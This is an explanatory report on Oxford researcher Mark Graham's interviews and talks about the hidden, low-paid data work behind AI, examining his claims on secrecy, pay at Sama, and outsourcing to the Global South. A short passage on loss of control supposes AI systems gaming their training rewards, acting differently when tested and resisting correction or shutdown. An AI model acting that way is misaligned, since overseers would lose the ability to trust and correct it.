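# Mark Graham's interviews, talks and commentary on the hidden labour behind AI

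## Mark Graham, Fairwork and the record of his public appearances

Mark Graham is Professor of Internet Geography at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford. He also directs Fairwork, a research project that scores companies out of 10 for how they treat workers. With James Muldoon and Callum Cant, both of the University of Essex, he wrote *Feeding the Machine: The Hidden Human Labour Powering AI*, which was published in Britain in July 2024. He has since presented the book's argument in newspapers, on radio and television, and in lectures. He holds that AI products depend on a very large number of badly paid workers, and that the companies selling those products prefer to keep those workers out of sight.

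Graham is an internet geographer, a researcher who studies where the internet's cables, users, content and jobs are and who benefits from their location. *Mark Graham*, a biography by his publisher, Canongate, traces his research on the global market for digital labour to Kenya in 2009, when the first submarine internet cables reached the country. That research led to several academic books, including *The Gig Economy* (2019), with Jamie Woodcock, and *The Digital Continent* (2022), with Mohammad Amir Anwar, on Africa's place in worldwide networks of digital work.

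He has also advised governments. The University of Oxford's profile *Professor Mark Graham* lists posts with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (an international body that advises on AI policy), with a G20 task force on digital technology and decent work in 2024, and with Britain's former aid ministry from 2014 to 2016. The profile also lists a selection of his press work. The older items are about gaps in digital maps, the western slant of Wikipedia and Google's skewed search results on the Holocaust. The first items about the workers behind AI date from 2024.

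Fairwork began in 2018, according to Verdict's *Workers powering the AI industry face terrible conditions*, an interview with Graham by the business magazine Investment Monitor. Its first trials were in India and South Africa, followed by Germany, Indonesia and Chile. At first the project looked only at platforms, companies such as Uber that connect customers and workers through an app. By July 2024, Graham said, it had scored almost 700 companies in 38 countries. According to the AI Data & Analytics Network's 2026 speaker biography, *Mark Graham*, Fairwork collaborates with more than 800 companies.

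### What data work is

Graham mostly discusses data work, the human work of preparing, labelling, checking or filtering the data that AI systems and online platforms use. For example, when Apple's voice assistant, Siri, fails to recognise a command, the case often goes to a person who works out what went wrong. Muldoon, Graham and Cant used this example in *What's behind the AI boom?*, a 2024 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times.

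Data annotation is a type of data work that involves tagging images, text, audio or video so that a computer program can learn from them. For example, people have to label the traffic lights and street signs in thousands of street photographs before a driverless car can tell them apart. Content moderation means reviewing online material and removing what breaks a company's rules, such as a violent video on a social network. Both examples come from the University of Oxford's *The hidden cost of AI* (2024), the fullest early interview with Graham alone.

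Many of these workers have no contract with the company whose product they improve. They work for outsourcing firms, which other companies hire to do tasks for them. The industry calls this business process outsourcing, or BPO. Sama, a Californian outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya, moderated content for Meta, the owner of Facebook, and labels data for machine learning.

Graham uses "AI production network" for all the firms and workers across countries that make an AI product possible, a much wider group than data workers and their employers. The book follows seven kinds of job. Besides annotators and moderators, the authors interviewed machine learning engineers, data centre technicians, writers, artists, and British warehouse staff, who do not build AI but whose work it directs. So "the workers behind AI" can mean a Kenyan annotator on less than $2 an hour or an Irish voice actor who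 discovered a synthetic copy of her own voice, and a claim about one may well not apply to the other.

### How the book began

Graham described the book's origin to NU-Q Views, a publication of Northwestern University in Qatar. After some years of scoring platforms, he thought the same method could work on the outsourcing firms he had been studying, which had by then become suppliers to the AI industry. Fairwork tried it on a single company in Kenya that marketed its services as ethical AI.

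The company gave the researchers full access, which Graham says the average firm in the sector will not do. "Workers were in tears," he recalled, and the stress was easy to feel. He and two colleagues decided that an academic report would not be enough. They wanted to tell readers that anyone who uses AI is dealing with a network of people.

He did not name the firm, but Sama is the obvious candidate. Sama invited Fairwork to audit its operations in Kenya and Uganda in 2023, and Fairwork initially found that the company met none of Fairwork's principles. According to *The Unmagical World of AI*, published by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Sama then committed to 24 changes and received 5 out of 10 in the Fairwork AI report of December 2023. That report grew out of a partnership with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. According to the Oxford Internet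 Institute, Graham led the project and Cant co-wrote the report. The country, date and people fit, but the identification is still an inference, and the match isn't perfect because Graham spoke of a company in Kenya, while the Sama audit also covered Uganda.

If the pilot was the Sama audit, the book went from first idea to bookshop in well under two years. On its page for *Feeding the Machine* (2024), Canongate advertises "thousands of hours of fieldwork over more than a decade". Both can be true, because the authors could draw on older research. When the Oxford interviewer asked him for the research behind the book, Graham pointed to his earlier books on African digital work, digital exclusion and the gig economy. But much of the fieldwork must have come before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it was not a decade of fieldwork on AI as people now understand it.

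### Who said what

Muldoon, Graham and Cant wrote *Feeding the Machine* together, and it is easy to attribute one's words to another. The Los Angeles Times article carries all three names, so a line from it is evidence of what they agreed to publish together. The Observer's interview of 6 July 2024 was also joint, and an answer can be attributed to Graham only where the newspaper names him. In the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast that November, he appeared with Alessio Bertolini, a Fairwork researcher.

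Graham did not take part in some interviews about the book. Muldoon was the only guest on *'Feeding the Machine' Spotlights the Human Laborers Behind AI*, from Forum, a programme on the San Francisco public radio station KQED. The Citizens, a British non-profit, also interviewed Muldoon alone. For *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI*, the American magazine In These Times interviewed Muldoon alongside Craig Gent, who had written a different book on technology and work.

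Even in the solo interviews, only the answers can safely be attributed to Graham. In a question to him, the Oxford interviewer credited him with a line about humans "forced to work like robots". Almost the same phrase appears in the Los Angeles Times article, which the three authors adapted from their book. The introduction to the Oxford interview also opens in nearly the same words as that article.

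Journalists add their own material, which tends to be the most quotable. The NU-Q Views piece opens in a Kenyan outsourcing centre, with annotators hunched over screens after 14-hour shifts. The interviewer wrote that scene, while the three authors themselves gave a figure of 10-hour days in the Los Angeles Times. Dini (2026), a long Italian feature by Antonio Dini that quotes Graham throughout, gives an estimate of 420 million people doing small digital tasks worldwide. Dini credits the estimate to European researchers, and it appears in none of the quotations from Graham. Those quotations are in Italian, so their exact English wording is unknown.

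### Where he has spoken

Graham's 2024 appearances were mostly for British audiences. The Observer interview came twelve days before publication, and Fairwork advertised two launch events with all three authors, one online and one at Pelican House in London. In November Graham was a guest on *Thinking Allowed*, Laurie Taylor's social science programme on BBC Radio 4. The notes to the episode, *Tech Workers* (2024), describe the research as "his study", although it had three authors. The other guest, Paula Bialski, talked about software developers at an unglamorous technology company. Nine days later Graham recorded the Oxford Internet Institute's *How to make gig work fair* (2024), which is about ride-hailing, food delivery and similar work and has little bearing on AI. The Los Angeles Times article is the only item from an American outlet with Graham's name on it. American outlets interviewed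 Muldoon instead.

The next year, attention moved to Germany and Denmark. A German edition had appeared by July 2025, and Graham linked on Bluesky to reviews in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and on the radio station Deutschlandfunk Kultur. He then appeared on *ttt – titel, thesen, temperamente*, a culture programme on the German public broadcaster ARD, in a segment that also included click workers the programme had met in its own investigation. The German weekly *der Freitag* interviewed him about the book, as did the Danish outlet Globalnyt, whose article begins with his memory of fibre cables being laid underground across East Africa. The translation explains the German interest well enough, but not the Danish interest, since the University of Oxford lists translations only into Chinese, German, Korean, Russian, Italian and Spanish.

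Graham continued to address English-speaking audiences in 2025, though they became more academic. At the July meeting of SASE, an international society for research on economy and society, he joined a featured panel with Uma Rani of the International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for work. SASE's *Mark Graham* is his speaker biography. Graham and Rani also invited papers for a session on AI production networks at the 2026 meeting of the American Association of Geographers. In October 2025, Graham gave a seminar at Oxford's Department of Social Policy and Intervention. The abstract, the University of Oxford's *The hidden human labour powering AI*, is mostly about applying Fairwork's gig-work method to AI suppliers.

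Graham also made a Rubik's cube about the AI business with the designers John Philip Sage and Carlos Romo-Melgar for a social science festival at the Museum of Oxford. He planned to give many copies away. Each side stands for one part of the business: products, invisible labour, data, environmental footprint, ownership and regulation. All six sides show glass-like synthetic insects, which represent the systems that users rarely notice.

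An Italian edition of the book brought a third round of press coverage in the spring of 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's press list *The AI bots making humans their wage slaves* (2026), named after a Daily Telegraph headline, includes a Corriere della Sera item on the book's release. Dini's feature followed in April. By then British newspapers were contacting Graham again, but for comment on their own stories. The Guardian asked him about people who sell recordings of their calls and texts to AI companies.

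| Date | Venue and format | Subject | Speakers | Text or recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2024 | The Observer, interview | The book | Muldoon, Graham, Cant | Full text |
| 12 July 2024 | Los Angeles Times, opinion article | Labour behind AI, with four proposals | Muldoon, Graham, Cant | Full text |
| 18 July 2024 | Online book launch | The book | Muldoon, Graham, Cant | Announcement only |
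| 19 July 2024 | University of Oxford, interview | Data work, worker power, regulation | Graham | Full text |
| 23 July 2024 | Pelican House, London, book launch | The book | Muldoon, Graham, Cant | Announcement only |
| 5 November 2024 | BBC Radio 4, *Thinking Allowed* | Hidden labour behind AI | Graham; Bialski on her own research | Audio, 29 minutes |
| 14 November 2024 | Oxford Internet Institute, podcast | Gig work | Graham, Bertolini | Audio |
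| 11 July 2025 | SASE annual meeting, panel | AI value chains and organising | Graham, Rani and others | Announcement only |
| About July 2025 | ARD, *ttt*, television segment | Data workers | Graham, click workers | Video |
| Mid-2025 | The Economist, press comment | Outsourcing and jobs in Africa | Graham among those quoted | Article |
| Summer or early autumn 2025 | Globalnyt, interview | "Digital sweatshops" | Graham | Article in Danish |
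| 16 October 2025 | University of Oxford, seminar in person and online | Fairwork and AI suppliers | Graham | Abstract only |
| Autumn 2025 | *der Freitag*, interview | The book | Graham | Article in German |
| 29 October 2025 | Museum of Oxford, exhibit | The Rubik's cube | Graham, Fairwork | Graham's description |
| Late October 2025 | NU-Q Views, interview | Origin of the book, AI in universities | Graham | Full text, edited |
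| Late 2025 or early 2026 | Investment Monitor, interview, also in Verdict | Suppliers, regulation, cheap reforms | Graham | Full text |
| 21 March 2026 | The Guardian, press comment | People selling personal data to AI firms | Graham among those quoted | Article |
| 24 March 2026 | Corriere della Sera, feature | The Italian edition | Graham | Article in Italian |
| 6 April 2026 | Daily Telegraph, press comment | Gig work behind AI training | Graham among those quoted | Article |
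| April 2026 | Dini, feature | Ghost workers, ethics as theatre | Graham | Full text in Italian |
| 22 September 2026 | Responsible AI Summit, panel | Auditing AI suppliers | Graham, on the programme | Announcement only |

Several of these dates are estimates. The order of Graham's Bluesky posts puts the ARD programme close to the SASE panel, Globalnyt before the October events, and *der Freitag* after he had begun to advertise those events. The NU-Q Views interviewer said the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 had happened "last week". Investment Monitor referred to a "recent omnibus" that weakened EU digital rules, so its piece probably dates from the months after the European Commission proposed one in November 2025. The Oxford Internet Institute lists Dini's feature under La Repubblica, but the cutting has the stamp of a quarterly.

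The Oxford Internet Institute published a second version of the Oxford interview, *The Hidden Human Cost of AI* (Graham, 2024), on 29 July 2024, with an extra question about further reading. Both versions record the same conversation and count once. The organiser's programme for the Responsible AI Summit listed Graham on an afternoon panel titled "Forgotten by Automation", but there is no confirmation that he took part. The table is probably least complete for the months after April 2026.

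## The claim that AI hides the people who make it work

Graham made this claim most fully in a July 2024 University of Oxford interview, when the interviewer asked what keeps the labour out of sight, and why. He said that people who drink coffee or buy shoes probably have some idea that a plantation worker handled the beans or that someone in a sweatshop put the shoes together. But AI is presented as automated, he said, so very few people can picture the work "on the other side of the screen". He said AI companies are "complicit in this subterfuge" because they want to look like innovators, not like the firms behind "vast digital sweatshops".

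The first step of Graham's argument is a modest claim. Few coffee drinkers could name the plantation their coffee came from, but they know there is one, and Graham argues that AI users lack even that rough picture. This is plausible, though he cited no survey. The second step, that companies arranged this ignorance, is harder to prove because a company can benefit from it without having arranged it.

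In 2025 he told NU-Q Views that the work stays hidden because companies all along the chain sign non-disclosure agreements with one another. A labelling company may get an order for 10 million images by a certain date, he said, and never learn that they are for, say, a new Apple product. He contrasted this with Uber, where the customer and the driver use the same app and "there's nothing opaque". When the interviewer asked why Fairwork had picked out AI, he replied that the same method could score hotels on how they treat their cleaners, but that his team chose AI data work because it is so hard to see into. On his account, bad conditions are common to many industries, and AI stands out for its opacity.

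His examples cover more than AI, however. In the Oxford interview he put content moderators alongside annotators. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024), an academic article with Graham as fourth author, excludes social media moderators whose work does not feed into AI production. The extract from *Feeding the Machine* in The Guardian (2024) opens with such a worker, a moderator in Nairobi whom the authors call Mercy, who found a video of her grandfather's fatal car crash in her queue. Her story is strong evidence of hidden labour at Meta but weaker evidence about AI.

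### The extraction machine

The book calls the whole system the "extraction machine". Cant explained the phrase in the Observer's joint interview. The University of Oxford's introduction to its interview attributes the idea to Graham, while the version published under Graham's name attributes it to the book. In his own answers, Graham used only a related image, saying that people will remain "fuel for the machine" until they force companies to change.

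In the metaphor, AI takes in physical labour, such as annotation and server repair, and natural resources, such as the electricity and water that data centres need. It also takes in what the authors call collective intelligence, meaning the writing, art and recorded voices that companies use as training data. It produces profit for shareholders and power for a small elite. Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, quotes the authors' summary, which includes the claim that "Without us, AI ceases to function."

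The idea widens the claim about invisibility, since a chatbot's user sees neither the annotator, the voice actor nor the water supply. But the claim that AI would cease to function without human labour holds for that labour as a whole, not for each job. If every annotator stopped work tomorrow, a finished model would keep answering questions, though its makers would find it harder to correct or improve. Ethics Unwrapped recommends the book but suspects that many readers will find it "overwrought". I think the difficulty is narrower. Nearly every business turns labour into profit for its owners, so the word "extraction" adds something only if the terms are unfair, and that depends on evidence about pay and conditions.

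### Two figures from the publicity

Muldoon, not Graham, said when promoting the book that annotation makes up 80% of the work behind AI products and that an hour of driving video takes 800 hours to label. Graham shares responsibility for the first figure, because the Guardian extract carries all three authors' names and puts annotation at roughly 80% of the time spent on training AI.

In the academic article, published in March 2024, Muldoon and colleagues instead write that collecting, organising and annotating datasets takes up 80% of the hours on each AI project, and they credit a 2019 report by Cognilytica, an AI research and advisory firm. Cognilytica's *AI Data Engineering Lifecycle Checklist* (2020) supports this broader wording. It puts "data preparation and engineering" at over 80% of the time in most projects, and lists labelling last, after tasks such as finding, combining and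 cleaning data. The firm based the estimate on its dealings with companies and agencies that use AI.

Labelbox (2022), which sells labelling software, cited a more detailed breakdown from a Cognilytica study, in which teams spent about 50% of their time creating and managing training data and another 15% on augmentation (making altered copies of existing examples). The 50% includes management as well as labelling. The 80% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for all data preparation in business projects around 2019, but the extract wrongly applies it to annotation alone. The figure also doesn't describe how companies build large chatbots today, because they start from huge collections of mostly unlabelled text.

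The 800-hour figure also appears in CloudFactory's *Training Data Hurdles for Autonomous Vehicles*, as an average for one hour of video, radar or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). CloudFactory sells human labelling, so it has an interest in a high number. The true figure must vary greatly with the task, since drawing a box around each car is much quicker than tracing every object in three dimensions.

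Software now does much of this labelling. Motional's *Technically Speaking Offline Perception* describes a dataset of 1,800 hours of driving, labelled entirely by software. At 800 hours of labelling per hour of driving, people would have needed 1.44 million hours to do the same work, or about 700 full-time workers for a year. The 800-hour figure may be fair for careful manual labelling, but it is no longer a good measure of how much human work goes into a driverless car.

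### What recent studies found about secrecy

The evidence for secrecy is better than the evidence for either figure. The labour rights organisation Equidem approached data workers in several countries for a 2025 investigation. Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee (2025) report in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence* that 75 of 105 workers in Colombia and 68 of 110 in Kenya, about two-thirds in total, declined to speak. Organisers and union leaders blamed non-disclosure agreements. The workers who refused may have had other reasons too, but a Kenyan labeller who did talk said he could tell his family nothing because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

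These agreements are between a worker and an employer, whereas Graham described agreements between companies. Together, the two kinds of agreement would keep workers from learning who the client is and the public from learning what the workers do.

In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, the Brazilian journalist Tatiana Dias (2026) found the same pattern in job listings. She spent a year mapping platforms that offer data work and joined the online groups where workers help each other. Listings often gave a nickname instead of the client's name. A project called "Spoofy Doo", for example, paid Egyptians to record videos that imitated security camera footage. Another bought pictures of people's identity documents, with no information about where they would end up. Workers who don't know the purpose of a task cannot refuse it on principle. Dias cites a Bureau of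 Investigative Journalism report that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military through Appen, a large data work platform.

In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), the Dutch non-profit SOMO linked Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to at least 30 data work suppliers, 18 of them used by Amazon. Dias reports that one big technology company accounted for 48% of a supplier's profits, which would leave that supplier in a weak position to argue about confidentiality. Amazon, Appen and Scale AI sent replies about pay, flexibility and human rights, but the statements Dias quotes do not explain why clients go unnamed. SOMO's work shows that outsiders can trace parts of the supply chain, although doing so is hard.

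Workers may also lack clear information about their own jobs. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) draws on a questionnaire answered by a network of content moderators. It also analyses employment arrangements, using information that workers obtained through their rights under European data protection law. The moderators reported short contracts and underpaid work. Because they belonged to an organised network, their answers cannot show how common these problems are across the 43 African countries where the researchers found outsourcing centres.

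*Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), by Germany's development agency, GIZ, reports that many workers have no written terms. The agency drew on consultations and existing research, as its *Engineered Precarities* (2026) explains, so it does not give a percentage. Graham's own project, Fairwork, found evidence of clear and accessible terms at seven of 16 online work platforms in its *Cloudwork Report 2025* (2025). But several of those platforms sell translation or freelance services, and a lack of evidence for the other nine does not prove that their terms were unclear.

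Companies can also be secretive about the people who help an AI product while it runs. For The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025), a column first published by the Financial Times, the writer asked three companies about the staff who support their vehicles remotely. Tesla and Aurora did not answer. Waymo named the outsourcing firm that employs its team and said that some of them work offshore, but would not give their number. This fits Graham's description of a product that looks more automated than it is, although Waymo was not hiding the team's existence.

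### Reasons for confidentiality

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. In Graham's Apple example, a company preparing a new product does not want its suppliers to reveal it. Training images may also show people's homes, faces or documents. Muldoon and colleagues note that outsourcing firms typically guarantee a level of information security that platforms cannot, which is part of what their clients pay for.

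Secrecy can also protect the workers, because a company that published its moderators' identities would put them in danger. In the Guardian extract, a moderator describes how members of a "liberation front" in a neighbouring country posted the names and pictures of Meta moderators online, with threats, because they disliked certain moderation decisions.

None of these reasons requires a worker to keep silent about hours, stress or pay. Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee accept agreements that protect proprietary data but object to those that leave workers afraid to speak to a therapist. A moderator's safety also does not depend on hiding which outsourcing firms Meta hires. Commercial caution can explain much of the secrecy without any plan to deceive the public, but it cannot justify the broadest agreements. The evidence supports Graham's description of the secrecy's effect well, but it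 does not establish the motive that his word "subterfuge" implies.

### How data work is changing

Another objection is that the hidden workforce of 2024 may already be out of date. Cognilytica expected as much. TechTarget's *Data preparation for machine learning still requires humans* summarises the firm's forecast that ready-trained models and better tools would reduce the labour needed for each new system. Carmakers' suppliers have since reported large savings:

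- Automotive World (2024) cites an estimate by the software company aiMotive that its tool cuts the labelling of a typical test drive from a couple of weeks to hours.
- NVIDIA describes an automatic system that reduced manual effort by 65% for one car-parts supplier. Applied to the 800-hour figure, that would leave 280 hours.
- In TWIML AI's *Zero-Shot Auto-Labeling* (2025), Jason Corso of the software company Voxel51 discusses its finding that automatic labels can rival human ones at much lower cost.

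All three companies sell automatic labelling, and CloudFactory, which argues that automatic labels are not accurate enough, sells the alternative. Automatic labelling clearly produces savings, though their exact size is unclear.

Chatbot developers now use AI feedback, in which one model grades another's answers against written instructions, a job that once went to human raters. They also train models on synthetic data, which other models have generated. Both methods let a company get more training out of each human judgement, but people still have to write the instructions and check whether the grades make sense.

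AI companies now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and mark difficult problems, sometimes at professional rates. "Digital sweatshop" is a poor description of that work, but education does not guarantee good treatment. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* begins with a man in Brighton who answered an advertisement to train language models shortly before starting a PhD in literature. CWA, an American union, describes similarly opaque subcontracting of data work in the United States.

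Even if each product takes less labour, the number of workers may not fall if companies build many more products. Muldoon and colleagues cite a market forecast that spending on data collection and labelling would grow from $2.22 billion in 2022 to $17.1 billion in 2030, though that forecast predates much of the recent automation. Graham's general point still holds, since expert raters are no more visible to a chatbot's users than annotators are. But a speaker who relies on the 2023 fieldwork in Kenya and Uganda is describing one part of a workforce that has become much more varied.

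### Present harms and loss of control

Near the end of the Oxford interview, Graham said that much of the discussion about AI had been about medium- to long-term existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He added, "However, the real risks of AI are already right here in the present," and went straight on to sweatshop campaigns. The evidence supports him if he meant that data workers are suffering now and deserve more attention, but he gave no reason to think that the existential risks are unlikely or not real.

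Researchers who fear a loss of control reason roughly as follows. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, but a system can learn to get high scores in ways they did not intend. Tests may miss this, especially if the system can tell that it is being tested. Meanwhile, companies are giving these systems more freedom to act, including to help develop their successors. If a system became much more capable than people and pursued aims of its own, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

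By 2026 some prominent researchers were describing this danger as years away, not decades, which weakens Graham's contrast between the future and the present. A risk can also exist before it causes harm, just as bad wiring is dangerous before it starts a fire.

The two concerns compete for journalists' attention, research money and lawmakers' time. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within a few years will reasonably put more effort into preventing it than into labour standards, and someone who thinks it very unlikely will do the opposite. They disagree mostly about probability and timing, and neither has to dismiss the other's concern.

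In practice they also share some interests, since both benefit if outsiders can inspect how companies train their models and if workers can report problems without fear of a lawsuit. Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee argue that silencing data workers deprives the public of knowledge about how AI works. Poor working conditions can also damage the training data. Dias found Brazilian workers who had about 90 seconds to check each social media post for Meta, and some of them used ChatGPT to get the answers. Developers who rely on human judgement to control a system therefore have good reason to care whether workers have enough time for each task.

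### Graham on machine intelligence

Graham told NU-Q Views in 2025 that AI isn't human intelligence but may be a different form of intelligence. He said he was not "in the camp saying it is just a smokescreen", unlike some critics of the industry, who regard AI's intelligence as an illusion created by hidden workers. Asked whether AI could reach human levels of thinking, he said he would never rule it out, and that the technology would take people to "unpredictable, fascinating, and terrifying places" within a decade or two. These comments are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of his 2024 remark about real risks.

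It does fit his argument about labour, which has never required AI to be fake. A system can be highly capable and still depend on people its users know nothing about.

Graham simplified how AI works. He described current systems as trying to predict the most likely thing to say, and added that human brains may do something similar. A language model's training does begin with prediction, but developers then reward the model for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, so a finished chatbot does not just repeat the most likely next words. Some of the preferences used in this training come from the data workers Graham studies.

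Graham was firmer about creativity. He accepted that AI can make new and unexpected things, but said that a human creator has sentience and purpose, and takes pleasure in the result. A person may feel their hair stand up at a new piece of music, and AI "won't experience that". He combined two separate questions here. Listeners can judge whether a tune is original by comparing it with older tunes, but whether its maker felt anything is a question about consciousness, and Graham gave no argument for why the answer must always be no for AI.

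## The claim that the costs fall on workers in the Global South

Graham says that workers in the Global South get the worst terms in the AI production network. He has given a historical reason and an economic one, which is much easier to test.

### The railway and the cables

In the Observer's joint interview of July 2024, Graham compared East Africa's fibre-optic cables with the British-financed railway to Mombasa and called both technologies of extraction. Presumably he meant that each connects the region to richer countries overseas, which take most of the value it carries.

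He has a good case that the railway's purpose was extractive. According to the World Bank's *Place, Productivity, and Prosperity*, British colonisers built the line from Mombasa to Lake Victoria to reach Uganda's resources and market, and Kenya was just the territory in between. But the line also drew other investment into Kenya, and the benefits outlasted the railway. Jedwab, Kerby and Moradi (2014), in *History, Path Dependence and Development*, found that the line determined where European settlers lived, and that the settlers determined where Kenya's main cities stood at independence.

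The cables are harder to judge. Hjort and Poulsen's *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* uses data from 12 countries to compare people close to a fibre line with people slightly further away, before and after the submarine cables arrived. Employment rose near the lines, even for less educated people, and so did average incomes. If that is right, "extraction" is at best an incomplete description of the cables' effects.

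Hjort and Poulsen's finding may not be right. Roodman (2024) reanalysed the data in a comment under the same title, and most of the gains shrank or vanished. Hjort and Poulsen had counted a place as connected only if it lay within about 560 metres of a line, although most Africans get broadband wirelessly. In one of the surveys, the "connected" places had less 3G coverage than the places they were compared with. When Roodman drew zones that matched real coverage better, the average gain in employment fell from 3.6 percentage points to about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero.

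Roodman's zones look like the better choice, so the cables probably raised employment less than economists first thought. That doesn't show that Graham is right about extraction, because the number of jobs a cable creates doesn't determine how much of the profit goes abroad.

### The planetary labour market

Graham's economic argument is older than his work on AI. In *The rise of the planetary labour market* (2018), he introduced a short New Statesman piece on what happens to work once most of the world's population is online. Graham and Anwar then developed the idea in *The global gig economy*. A labour market needs a place where employers and workers can find each other, and online platforms provide one that spans the planet. Clients can hire almost anywhere, while workers stay where they are and compete with everybody. They argue that such a market "exists to take advantage of" geography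 rather than abolishing it.

They illustrated this with interviews with 65 Upwork freelancers in five African countries. One, a South African data entry worker, was angry that people in India and the Philippines kept underbidding her. Graham and Anwar chose the interviewees for variety, so the interviews cannot show how common such experiences are. They also counted Upwork's registered workers on one day in October 2018 and found that fewer than 7% had ever earned at least a dollar there. The surplus of workers extended to rich countries. About 4% of the Americans had found work, compared with 11% of the Filipinos.

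In the 2024 University of Oxford interview, Graham applied the idea to data work. If regulation raises costs in Kenya, he said, the jobs can move to India, and if India raises costs they can move to the Philippines. Regulators therefore have to choose "between bad jobs or no jobs".

In an invented example, a client signs a contract for 100,000 hours of labelling, beginning in Kenya. An hour costs the client $2.00 in Kenya, $2.30 in India and $2.50 in the Philippines. Moving the contract to another country adds $0.20 an hour, mostly for training new staff.

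| Invented step | Cost if the work stays | Cheapest alternative, with moving cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | Kenya, $2.00 | India, $2.50 | Stays in Kenya |
| Kenya's rules add $0.40 | Kenya, $2.40 | India, $2.50 | Stays in Kenya |
| Kenya's rules add $0.60 instead | Kenya, $2.60 | India, $2.50 | Moves to India |
| India's rules then add $0.60 | India, $2.90 | Philippines, $2.70 | Moves to the Philippines |

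Kenya can raise costs by up to 50 cents without losing the contract, because India is 30 cents cheaper and moving the work there costs 20 cents. If the whole increase goes into wages, the 40-cent rule gives Kenyan workers an extra $40,000. Under the 60-cent rule, they lose the contract, which is worth $200,000.

So far this limits wages but hasn't lowered anyone's pay. Graham's "race to the bottom" also requires a country to cut its standards to get the work back. To win the contract from the Philippines, Kenya would have to bring its cost below $2.30, which means undoing at least half of its 60-cent rule.

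This depends on the cost of moving the work. If moving cost $1.00 an hour, Kenya would have $1.30 of room instead of 50 cents. Graham's research suggests that moving is not always cheap. According to Fairwork's summary, *Digital Work in the Planetary Market*, which he edited with Fabian Ferrari, found that labour remains "geographically sticky". A new supplier has to learn the client's instructions. Some tasks also need tight security or a particular language, so moderating posts in Amharic isn't easy to move, though labelling images in English probably is.

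Graham ended this part of the interview by citing the economist Joan Robinson's remark that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is "nothing compared to the misery of ...". He used it to explain why regulators in poor countries are stuck, but an outsourcing firm could use the same remark to promote itself.

### What the workers earn

Graham had already made concessions on pay. In *Digital labour at economic margins*, Anwar and Graham (2020) set out to make visible the African workers who help build driverless cars, search engines and machine-learning systems. Their five-year study included interviews and group discussions with more than 200 people, among them workers, managers and officials. In a Social Europe article based on the study, they wrote that they were not claiming that many of these workers were badly paid by local standards, or ungrateful for their jobs. They objected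 that the workers received a tiny fraction of the profits, and that high unemployment led people to judge the jobs too favourably and say too little about the risks.

The book's publicity leads with a starker figure. A review in the trade magazine Publishers Weekly highlights an annotator from rural Uganda who earns the equivalent of $1.16 an hour. That wage means little without Ugandan prices for comparison, however terrible it sounds to a reader in London or New York.

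The best comparison comes from *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), a field study of the outsourcing firm Sama in Nairobi and in Gulu, a city in northern Uganda. Graham is its third author. Sama advertised that it paid a living wage, meaning enough for a worker and family to live decently, which it calculates for each location. In April and May 2023 the researchers compared Sama's living-wage estimates for 2022 with the base pay that workers reported.

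| Worker | Monthly base pay | Sama's living-wage estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi, newcomers | $146 | $201 | 27% below |
| Nairobi, from a payslip | $173 | $201 | 13% below |
| Nairobi, another annotator | $205 | $201 | 2% above |
| Gulu, lowest reported | $167 | $220 | 24% below |
| Gulu, highest reported on the bottom pay scale | $215 | $220 | 2% below |

The real gap was probably wider, because the wages are from 2023 but the estimates are from 2022, and Sama's figure for Kenya rose by 14.3% in a single year. However, the table leaves out bonuses and benefits, and a senior manager said that every worker reached the living wage once Sama counted those. Another senior employee said the company liked to use its "flexibility" to pay a bit below the estimate.

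The $1.16 hourly wage is close to the living wage estimate for Gulu. It comes to about $201 a month for a 40-hour week, which is below the estimate, and $226 for the 45 working hours a week that Sama's staff described, which is slightly above it. These amounts are more consistent with a worker on the edge of a living wage than with one in destitution, but they don't account for unpaid overtime.

Overtime and insecurity are the stronger part of the case against Sama. Management told the researchers that most employees might have yearly contracts, but most workers said theirs lasted one or three months, and some had contracts for a single week. Between projects, the company put people "on the bench" without pay, sometimes for months. Workers who missed their targets sometimes stayed an extra hour unpaid, or came in for five or six hours on a Saturday. Some workers described managers who benched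 pregnant women to avoid paying maternity leave, or who demanded sex in return for a job.

This evidence comes from 46 interviews, most of which Sama arranged, and from further interviews with current and former staff whom the researchers found independently. The workers Sama selected would tend to speak well of the company. The second group had reasons to be harsher, since it included people Sama had made redundant or whose contracts had lapsed during a union drive. The interviews can't be used to estimate percentages for the whole workforce, but the researchers could check one group's accounts against the other's.

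The 2023 figures are also out of date for Sama itself. By December of that year, the company had raised base pay to the living wage, made 12-month contracts standard and dropped its screen-monitoring software, and some of the original interviewees confirmed the changes. Muldoon and colleagues suspect that conditions elsewhere are similar or worse, though they did not study other firms systematically.

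### The case for outsourcing

The Economist gave the optimistic view in the headline of a 2025 article that also quotes Graham, "Call centres could be a gold mine for Africa". According to African Business' *Africa's outsourcing boom* (2024), Africa has 1.2 million full-time outsourcing jobs, and the outsourcing firm CCI Global, which has an obvious interest in a high forecast, expects up to 1.5 million more by 2030. Daily Maverick (2025) reports nearly 100,000 call centre workers in Cape Town. Most of these outsourcing workers answer customers' calls rather than train AI, and AI may well take over some of their work.

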